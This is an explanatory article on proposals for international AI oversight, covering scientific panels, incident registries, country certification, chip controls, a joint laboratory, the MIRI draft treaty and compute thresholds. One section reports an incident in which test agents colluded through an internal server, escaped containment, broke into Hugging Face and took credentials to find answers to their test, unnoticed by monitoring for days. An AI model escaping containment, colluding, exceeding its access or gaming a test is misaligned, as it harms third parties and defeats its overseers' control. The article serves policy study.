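# Global oversight of AI: proposed international bodies, surveillance and verification, and whether states would accept them

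## Why states might need common rules for AI

International oversight of artificial intelligence means rules that several states agree on for developing or using AI, with some way to check that those states comply. The rules mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. Proposals range from a panel of scientists that publishes assessments, which the United Nations already has, to a treaty that would stop the largest training projects and send inspectors into data centres. No international body has such inspection powers over AI today.

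Some supporters of oversight worry mainly that people will use AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Others worry about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and about humans losing control of it. The strength of the regime they want depends largely on which of these dangers they fear.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that fix how strongly its parts influence one another. Developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and code, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

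Much of that money buys compute, meaning both the arithmetic and the hardware that does it. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The same experts estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a common unit, does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 10,000 H100s need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips draw about 10 megawatts and, at 2025 prices of roughly $30,000 each, cost around $300 million, excluding the building and electricity.

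The finished model, by contrast, is a file that its developer or a thief can copy to another data centre. Running each copy still takes chips, but far fewer than training did. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no company or government can recall the weights once they are published.

Most proposals for oversight start with the chips because data, algorithms and weights can be copied at almost no cost, while AI chips are expensive and only a few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain in which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns. An inspector could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to the rack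 where it is installed.

Chips already in use are harder to locate, even when their owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of identified data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for just 15% of the chips.

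The number of chips that matters also changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that holds, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years.

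### The argument for international rules

Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. One state's restraint loses much of its effect if developers in another state carry on.
3. Each state expects to gain by moving first, so few will hold back alone.
4. Therefore national law, however good, may not be enough.

Malicious software and pathogens can spread across borders, and AI is already relevant to both. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

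Supporters of international oversight most often cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including one unreleased research model, could break into software. The models had reduced safeguards, and controls were supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages through an internal software server and found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, largely to look for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and credentials. No human had directed them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and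 later called the incident a "warning shot". Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the agents' conduct, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The breach is only suggestive evidence for the first premise, because both companies are based in the United States. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a local failure of this sort could spread across national borders. It also suggested that AI safety may now be a matter of shared security among states as well as corporate governance. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

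A sceptic could accept all this and still object that cross-border harm is ordinary. States deal with fraud and malware through police cooperation, without inspecting one another's computers. That seems right for most harms, so the first premise alone supports only modest measures, such as shared incident reporting. The case for inspectors depends on showing that some harm would be too large or too permanent to repair afterwards. The evidence for that is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that worry is common among specialists, but it doesn't measure the danger itself.

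The second premise depends on how far behind the followers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. They concede that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence, so these estimates of when a rival would catch up are little help in predicting when anything dangerous would arrive. A follower that learns by imitating the leader might also slow down once the leader stops. And many kinds of restraint work even if only one state adopts them. A state that requires its laboratories to secure their test environments has fewer accidents at home whatever other states do. The premise applies when restraint means not building something, because somebody else can then build it.

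Companies and governments behave as if moving first brings an advantage, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management. The case for a treaty is complicated because this advantage depends on whether a superintelligence can be controlled. If nobody can control one, the state that builds it first gains nothing, and stopping is in its own interest even without an agreement. A state that thinks it could control one has strong reason to race and little reason to sign. The value of a treaty therefore depends largely on what governments believe about the danger. It helps most when a government is worried enough to stop if the others stop but not worried enough to stop alone.

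The remaining objection is that states do not need common rules, because the people who run the laboratory are the ones who can prevent an accident, and national law and company liability are enough to govern them. The Hugging Face breach fits this view rather well. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. A team inside the company noticed the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the board meant. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, notes that many observers read OpenAI's talk of an "unprecedented" incident as an attempt to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. The company and the victim were both known, and the case fell under one country's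 courts. A duty to report such warnings and a credible threat of damages might have stopped the agents in June.

That is a good argument about this breach, but it is weaker in other cases. Damages are paid after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters poorly where the loss could be enormous. A court in one country has little hold over a developer in another, and less over an anonymous user of an open-weight model. The objection also relies on stronger national law than existed at the start of 2026, when risk management by AI companies was still largely voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it compulsory. A treaty would still need national law, because a state that signs one has to make its own companies comply through statutes, regulators and courts.

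The case for common rules therefore depends on the risk they are meant to address. Good national laws and some shared reporting would deal with most of the risk from accidents and crime, but they would not be enough for a technology that nobody anywhere should build yet. Scher and colleagues support the stricter international controls that such a technology would call for, but they list several drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, costs to industry, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and new openings for authoritarian abuse.

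### Verification, surveillance, treaties and pledges

Verification means checking whether a state keeps an agreed rule, using methods the parties have accepted. For example, an inspector might enter a declared data centre under a treaty and repeat part of a training run to see whether the operator described it truthfully. Surveillance is continuous observation of places, hardware or people, with or without consent. An intelligence agency conducts surveillance when it searches another country for unreported data centres.

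Surveillance and verification overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends national intelligence operations, physical inspections, and security cameras pointed at the chips. A camera that the owner has agreed to is surveillance used for verification. The distinction still matters because a government might accept cameras over its chips but refuse any surveillance of its scientists.

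A binding treaty creates obligations under international law, so if one state breaks it, the others have a legal complaint, though not necessarily a remedy. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, have drafted such a treaty, though no state is bound by it. Its parties would have to prohibit training runs above a fixed size and open their data centres to monitoring.

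A voluntary pledge creates no such obligation. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two political leaders signed a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In it, they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards and enable verification, but none of them has agreed to admit inspectors.

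### What "politically feasible" means

People often dismiss strong proposals as infeasible without saying what they mean. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) starts by roughly defining a feasible state of affairs as one we could actually bring about. It then separates a categorical test, whether something could happen at all, from a comparative one, whether it is more feasible than the alternatives.

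Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, formally defines both a categorical test of feasibility and a degree of feasibility. An outcome *O* passes the categorical test if some agent has an action *A* for which P(*O* | *A*) > 0. Only hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature or absolute budget limits, can make it fail. Almost any treaty passes this test, so the degree of feasibility is the useful measure. It is P(*O* | max *A*), the probability of the outcome given the best action open to the agent. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's unwillingness, lower that probability without making it zero, and they can weaken over time.

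A claim that something is feasible has to specify an agent who can act. Humanity is not such an agent in the claim "Humanity could simply stop", because the world's states have no common procedure for deciding. Finland's government is one, and for it American and Chinese reluctance is a soft constraint, which makes success less likely but not impossible. For an American president, reluctance in China or the Senate is a constraint, but the president's own reluctance is not, because Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent tries.

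Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that this assumption hides whatever keeps agents from trying. Silva (2019) defends it in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, arguing that a legislator can cast a vote even if she would probably lose her seat over it. Silva may well be right about moral blame, but someone designing a treaty needs a forecast and should treat the risk of losing the seat as an obstacle. The political feasibility of an AI oversight measure is therefore how likely the necessary states are to adopt and keep it if its supporters try, given those states' interests and domestic politics.

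On this definition, "no state wants it now" and "no state could come to want it" are different claims. The first describes what states want at a particular time, as Scher and colleagues did when they wrote that, as of mid-2025, the United States and China were not worried enough to agree to a halt. The second means that no future argument, accident or bargain could change a state's mind. Supporting it would take different evidence, for instance that any workable inspection would expose secrets that no major power could accept losing.

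It would be a mistake to assume that leaders will act on AI risk just because they could. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act once they understood the risk, but this is a prediction. The September statement lends it a little support, since the signatories mentioned AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real systems. But exploring an institution commits the signatories to little, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed.

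If states wait for attitudes to change, they could also lose the means to check compliance with a rule before they come to want it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider only what is technically possible, find that detecting hidden facilities becomes intractable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

### The order of decisions

Anyone who designs or judges an international regime for AI faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the options for later ones.

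1. **What should the body do?** A panel that assesses evidence needs experts and access to information. A body that licenses or forbids training needs legal powers over things that governments and companies guard closely.
2. **Where does the limit lie?** It might be an amount of compute, a dangerous ability or a kind of research. A lower limit catches more, and it brings many more sites and people under the rules.
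3. **How will the parties check compliance?** Chips that a state has declared, chips that it has hidden, and researchers who may need few chips at all call for different methods, with very different costs to secrecy and privacy.
4. **What follows a violation?** Somebody has to decide that one has happened, and then has to be able to act, possibly against a major power.
5. **Which states must agree, and what would bring them to it?** The answer may send the designer back to the first decision, because a weaker body that the necessary states will join can achieve more than a strong one that they refuse.

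## Choosing what an international AI body should do

People often call for an international body before deciding what it should do. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and put them into effect, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. But they did not specify the red lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* (2025). Without specific red lines, nobody can tell whether enforcement needs a small secretariat or several thousand inspectors.

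*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international AI body could have. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then matches functions to goals. Making national regulations consistent requires only standards and some help applying them, but restraining a race between major powers requires monitoring and control of inputs, which affect the things states guard most closely.

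*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts a wider literature into seven models of institution. The proposals below mostly neglect one of them, a body for stabilisation and emergency response.

### Assessing the evidence

The least intrusive body would only study AI. Ho and colleagues propose one called the Commission on Frontier AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would publish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits. Any state could join, and the commission would have no power over anyone.

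The world already has two bodies of roughly this kind, the UN's scientific panel and the one that produces the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers for the report. The advisers gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

A panel has no enforcement power, and its evidence quickly goes out of date. Ho and colleagues also warn that research on advanced AI is thin and that governments may politicise the panel's work. A few companies hold much of the best evidence and choose what to share. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI decided which week of its agents' conduct outside researchers would examine.

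One argument for a panel is that governments' beliefs about the danger of AI largely determine whether they want a treaty at all, so a trusted account of the evidence could matter more than another draft treaty clause. This is a good reason to have a panel, but it doesn't justify relying on one alone.

### Recording failures and setting containment standards

On 13 October 2026, 463 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for something a little stronger. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should by default "air-gap" them, running them on computers with no connection to outside networks. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways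 of giving such models access and to record containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment meant to hold it. Developers should have to report those failures to the body, which would eventually publish them.

The first two recommendations complement each other. An air gap also blocks useful work, because much of what people want from an AI agent requires the internet. The body's standards would give developers a way to reconnect their models safely.

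Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories partly agree with him, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). This doesn't weaken their proposal, because shared standards and a record of past failures are appropriate responses to engineering failures. LeCun's point is a much stronger argument against a treaty to halt AI than against a registry.

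A more serious weakness is that a registry contains only what developers notice and report. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. A rule limited to containment failures might also have missed the message board that an OpenAI team spotted in May, since it was arguably not yet such a failure. A useful duty to report would have to include near misses, and national law would have to penalize developers that fail to report, because an international registry cannot fine a company. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate. The month before, six American technology companies had signed a White House safety accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism.

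Attackers could also learn from published failures, which may be why the signatories wrote "eventually". They did not list member states. The registry would be of little use without the states where frontier developers work, today mainly the United States and China.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a "technology stability board" that would collect incident reports and regulate testing, evaluation and release. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) suggests that the scientists' proposed regulator may therefore already be in development. That seems too optimistic, because Solomon has only raised the idea, and a board that can hold back a new model needs far more authority than one that only collects incident reports.

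### Certifying whole countries

A registry relies on each state to compel its own companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to put pressure on the states. They would create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. The scheme would work like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI.
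2. Each state's own regulator applies the standards to the companies on its territory.
3. The organization checks the state's laws and how well the state enforces them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions.
5. A state has to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

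The last step cleverly addresses the usual reason sanctions fail, which is that each state would rather leave the punishing to others. A state that keeps trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

The models for an international AI body are the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force publishes the names of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them.

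*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a partial consensus among perhaps just a few major players. Outsiders would then join to keep their access to the market. Poorer states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, and states with leading laboratories could keep foreign inspectors out, since domestic regulators would deal with the companies. The standards could address anything from biased algorithms to threats to public safety.

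The scheme works well against a small country that needs the market, but it is much less convincing against a large one such as the United States. If the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to give up American models and the products that contain them. They would be more likely to change the standard. Trager and colleagues would avoid this problem by creating the regime only once states broadly agree on the minimum. That is sensible, but the standards will then seldom go beyond what the biggest members already tolerate.

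It would also be hard to trace which products were made using uncertified models, since an office chair designed with one looks like any other chair. In practice, the import ban would probably apply to AI services but not to goods such as furniture.

### Inspecting data centres and controlling chips

An inspectorate would examine the machines themselves, rather than laws and regulators as certification does. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would begin by setting standards and helping states apply them, and might later audit compliance as the IAEA does. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although they think major powers could share an interest in safety.

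The most developed version comes from Belfield (2025), in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. The long title lists four linked institutions:

- **National regulation.** Each state would require risk assessments and approval for very large training runs, along with reports on how data centres use their chips.
- **An International AI Agency.** It would harmonise the national systems, monitor them and certify those that meet the standard.
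- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** States without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.
- **An allied project.** The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together with private companies.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards and get help with civilian nuclear power. The equivalent reward in Belfield's proposal is access to chips. Withholding chips is a narrower penalty than Trager and colleagues' import ban, and it looks easier to apply. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so nobody has to trace AI through a supply chain.

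A Secure Chips Agreement would have the least leverage over China, the state that matters most to an American government. Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales to China of certain chips and of the machines that make them. China could easily see the agreement as the same policy with international approval, especially alongside a frontier project led by the United States. And the more chips China makes for itself, the less it loses by staying out.

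A supporter of Belfield's plan can answer that the agreement, unlike export controls, would let China buy chips if it met a condition. That would be a real offer if the United States were willing to make it.

The chip agreement would also give the agency a penalty of its own. It could withdraw a violator's certificate, which would stop the violator's next shipment of chips. The IAEA, as Trager and colleagues point out, can only refer violations to the UN Security Council. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, so a state could stockpile chips, expel the inspectors and train models for some time.

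### Building frontier AI in one place

Except for Belfield's allied project, these institutions would leave frontier development to its current developers. Other proposals would also have states do some AI work together. The mildest is Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, modelled partly on the European particle physics laboratory CERN. It would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to study how to make AI safer, and nobody else would have to stop developing AI. A few rich states could fund it. The main difficulties are that companies might refuse access to their models and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they do the most good.

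Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks.) MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train AI above a compute limit. Its members would order cloud companies to block larger training runs elsewhere, and would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

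Inside MAGIC, scientists with security clearances would work on a network cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them easier to interpret and control. They would extend a design's abilities only after proving it safe, and would stop if they could not prove it. The first products would be specialised scientific tools, for use in medicine for example, and MAGIC would share the results among its members.

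The plan is meant to prevent loss of control over AI and to end the race that makes developers careless. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, argues that a laboratory without competitors has no reason to hurry.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safer designs may perform worse. They also say that one laboratory would probably explore fewer ideas than many would, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten. Its research could be dangerous if it leaked, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model would also make the largest models more capable. Openness to all members conflicts with secrecy, so they suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the research.

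That may be right for security, but Brazil would give up the right to build advanced AI in exchange for a share of the benefits from a laboratory that its own scientists might not be allowed to enter. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that states like Brazil have little influence over AI companies today and would still gain safety and economic benefits. However, they do not set out who would vote on what inside MAGIC, which is a large gap in a plan to give one institution a monopoly on advanced AI.

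Their historical evidence on secrecy is also weaker than it looks. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a secret programme involving some 130,000 people. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoriums. This founding group would have to account for most advanced AI development. If the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the group would now have to include China.

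### Stopping

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a moratorium like MAGIC's but no laboratory. They argue that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims people want. Moving the work to one secure site would not solve that problem. They would prefer to stop the work until somebody knows how, which they think could take decades. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and a conference version appeared in July 2026.

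MIRI's *Summary* describes the fifteen articles. Article I prohibits superintelligence, and Article II defines the terms, including the compute thresholds. Article III sets up an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body below it has divisions that track chips, evaluate models and oversee the research rules. Its director-general can change a key threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

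Articles IV to VII cover training and hardware. A company that wants to do a training run between the lower and upper thresholds must first send the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. The technical body then monitors the run, can ask for data about the model at set points, and can pause the run if it sees something alarming. Runs above the upper threshold are forbidden, except for certain specialised runs that the technical body may authorise.

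To make this checkable, states would move every cluster of AI chips above a small size into monitored facilities. A cluster at that limit cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about the size a well-funded university laboratory might own. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and any facility that could not show what its chips were doing would have to close.

Hardware rules alone would become less effective as algorithms improved, so Articles VIII and IX restrict research. The technical body could monitor or ban work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that greatly reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs. Each state would need an agency to enforce these restrictions domestically. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal.

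Article X covers intelligence sharing, whistleblower protection and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. Article XI gives a state five days to answer an inquiry. Article XII lists what states may do about an attempt to build superintelligence, from sanctions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military attacks as a last resort. The remaining articles cover testing new models to keep the thresholds current (XIII), amendments and a review every three years (XIV), and withdrawal after twelve months' notice (XV).

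This is the only proposal here with powers close to those needed to prevent superintelligence anywhere. It would also require the most from states, and two parts of its design look fragile even if states were willing to accept it.

The Council must agree unanimously to approve a challenge inspection. Going by the summary, then, either of the two founders, China and the United States, could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which Article X commits both to use, and on the threat to leave. Washington and Moscow did limit their nuclear arsenals without a higher authority to enforce the limits, but they were counting missiles and bombers, which are easier to see from a satellite than the work a chip is doing.

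The other is the use of force. MIRI argues that states which fear superintelligence may attack each other's facilities anyway, so a treaty should provide alternatives and set limits. Article XII requires an attacker to try other means first except in an emergency, minimise collateral harm, explain its actions publicly, and stop once the dangerous work stops. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. At first, though, the Council's two members would also be the states most able to carry out such an attack, and either could presumably veto a finding against itself. A third country might well feel less safe under this arrangement. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all states to join, either for security guarantees and access to permitted AI or because of sanctions.

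ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, proposes a different way to reach a halt. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. It begins with national laws that would ban superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of a controlled environment. A treaty and international institutions would follow, including a joint laboratory much like MAGIC. A parliament can pass such a law without waiting for the United States and China to agree, but the law would do little to prevent superintelligence if the country had no frontier developers. The plan still depends on the leading states adopting the same bans fairly soon.

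### Matching powers to purpose

The table gives the smallest membership each body would need to do its job. For the more ambitious bodies, this minimum is a matter of judgement, and it would change if chipmaking or frontier AI development spread to more countries.

| Body | Function | Powers it needs | Minimum membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess evidence | None over states, but access to company data would help | Any group of states that experts and governments trust |
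| Incident registry | Record failures and standardise containment | National laws that make developers report | The states where frontier developers work |
| International AI Organization | Certify national regulation | Review of each state's laws, plus import and export bans in members' law | Enough large markets that exclusion hurts |
| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | Monitor national systems and control chip sales | Access to information on large data centres, and control of chip exports | The states that dominate the chip supply chain, including the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands |
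| AI Safety Project | Do shared safety research | Funding, compute and access to models | A few rich states and at least one cooperative developer |
| MAGIC | Develop advanced AI as a monopoly | A ban on large training runs elsewhere, chip controls and very strong security | The United States and China at the start, then every state able to host a large run |
| MIRI agreement | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Monitoring of chips and research, inspections, sanctions and possibly force | The United States and China at the start, then every state able to host a prohibited run |

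The international body that states would most easily accept may be unable to do the most important job. Suppose governments founded Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization and told it to prevent superintelligence. Even if every company complied and every major state earned its certificate, a government could move its best laboratory into the defence ministry, outside the organization's civilian remit.

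Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A laboratory that a state takes over for such purposes therefore leaves the organization's remit immediately. The state keeps its certificate and continues to receive chips, and the rules give its trading partners no grounds to cut it off. If a rival's spies notice the takeover, the organization cannot help, and the rival has a strong reason to start its own secret project. This would not be a flaw in the original plan, which deliberately left military AI to a separate, slower process.

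## Setting the limit that states must keep

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Testing whether a model meets that definition would be too dangerous, so a treaty has to forbid something that inspectors can measure earlier. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

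### What a rule can measure

A limit can apply to the compute in a training run, the speed of the hardware, the abilities of the finished model, or the research behind it.

Proposals usually set the limit on training compute. A developer can estimate the FLOP before starting a run, an inspector can check the estimate against the chips, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a compute threshold doesn't account for gains from better data and algorithms. It also doesn't restrict the use of finished models, so a threshold adopted now would not by itself stop anyone from running the models that broke into Hugging Face.

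Hardware speed is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips without seeing any code. A speed limit also affects models that already exist, since running them takes chips. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for caps on both training and operation, to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. But a slow cluster can still complete a large training run if its owner waits long enough. Memory and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using these only for secondary checks, because they vary too much to give a clear trigger.

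A limit on models' abilities would address the danger directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Restrictions on research could cover advances that need few chips, but enforcing them would require monitoring people as well as machines.

### Four proposed limits

Four proposals give numerical limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten have compiled. Each would forbid training runs above a strict limit, and three also set a lower level at which licensing or monitoring begins. Two also set a strict limit on hardware speed.

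| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware speed forbidden above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

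Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, where crossing the ceiling brings closer scrutiny.

MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025, while a limit of 10²⁷ would leave room for a tenfold increase. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would allow runs larger than those of 2025 if developers had a licence. MIRI would forbid anyone to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations besides the richest companies.

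MIRI would let people keep using the older models, partly because nobody can recall those with open weights. But it would forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training on them, meaning further training that adapts or improves a model after its initial training.

### Turning chips into FLOP

Limits on training and limits on hardware are connected by a simple formula:

**total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time**

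Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Take 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation:

- Together they perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- They reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict limit, in about five years.

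The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and calculations with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot lower a run's counted total by changing the number format.

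The protection disappears if somebody combines clusters. Ten clusters, with chips that cost about $5 million at 2025 prices, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on a task.

The same formula shows that the two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP differ more than they appear to. *A Narrow Path* allows a speed of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the training limit did. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take nine and a half months.

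### Why a fixed limit erodes

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute required for a given level of ability threefold each year, and this is now the usual estimate. At that rate, a limit *L* would have to fall to *L* / 3ᵗ after *t* years to keep allowing the same level of ability.

Over three years, that is a factor of 27. If MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP stayed the same, a legal run after three years could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To prevent this, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink in proportion, from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think it would be wrong to monitor those, so their draft also restricts research.

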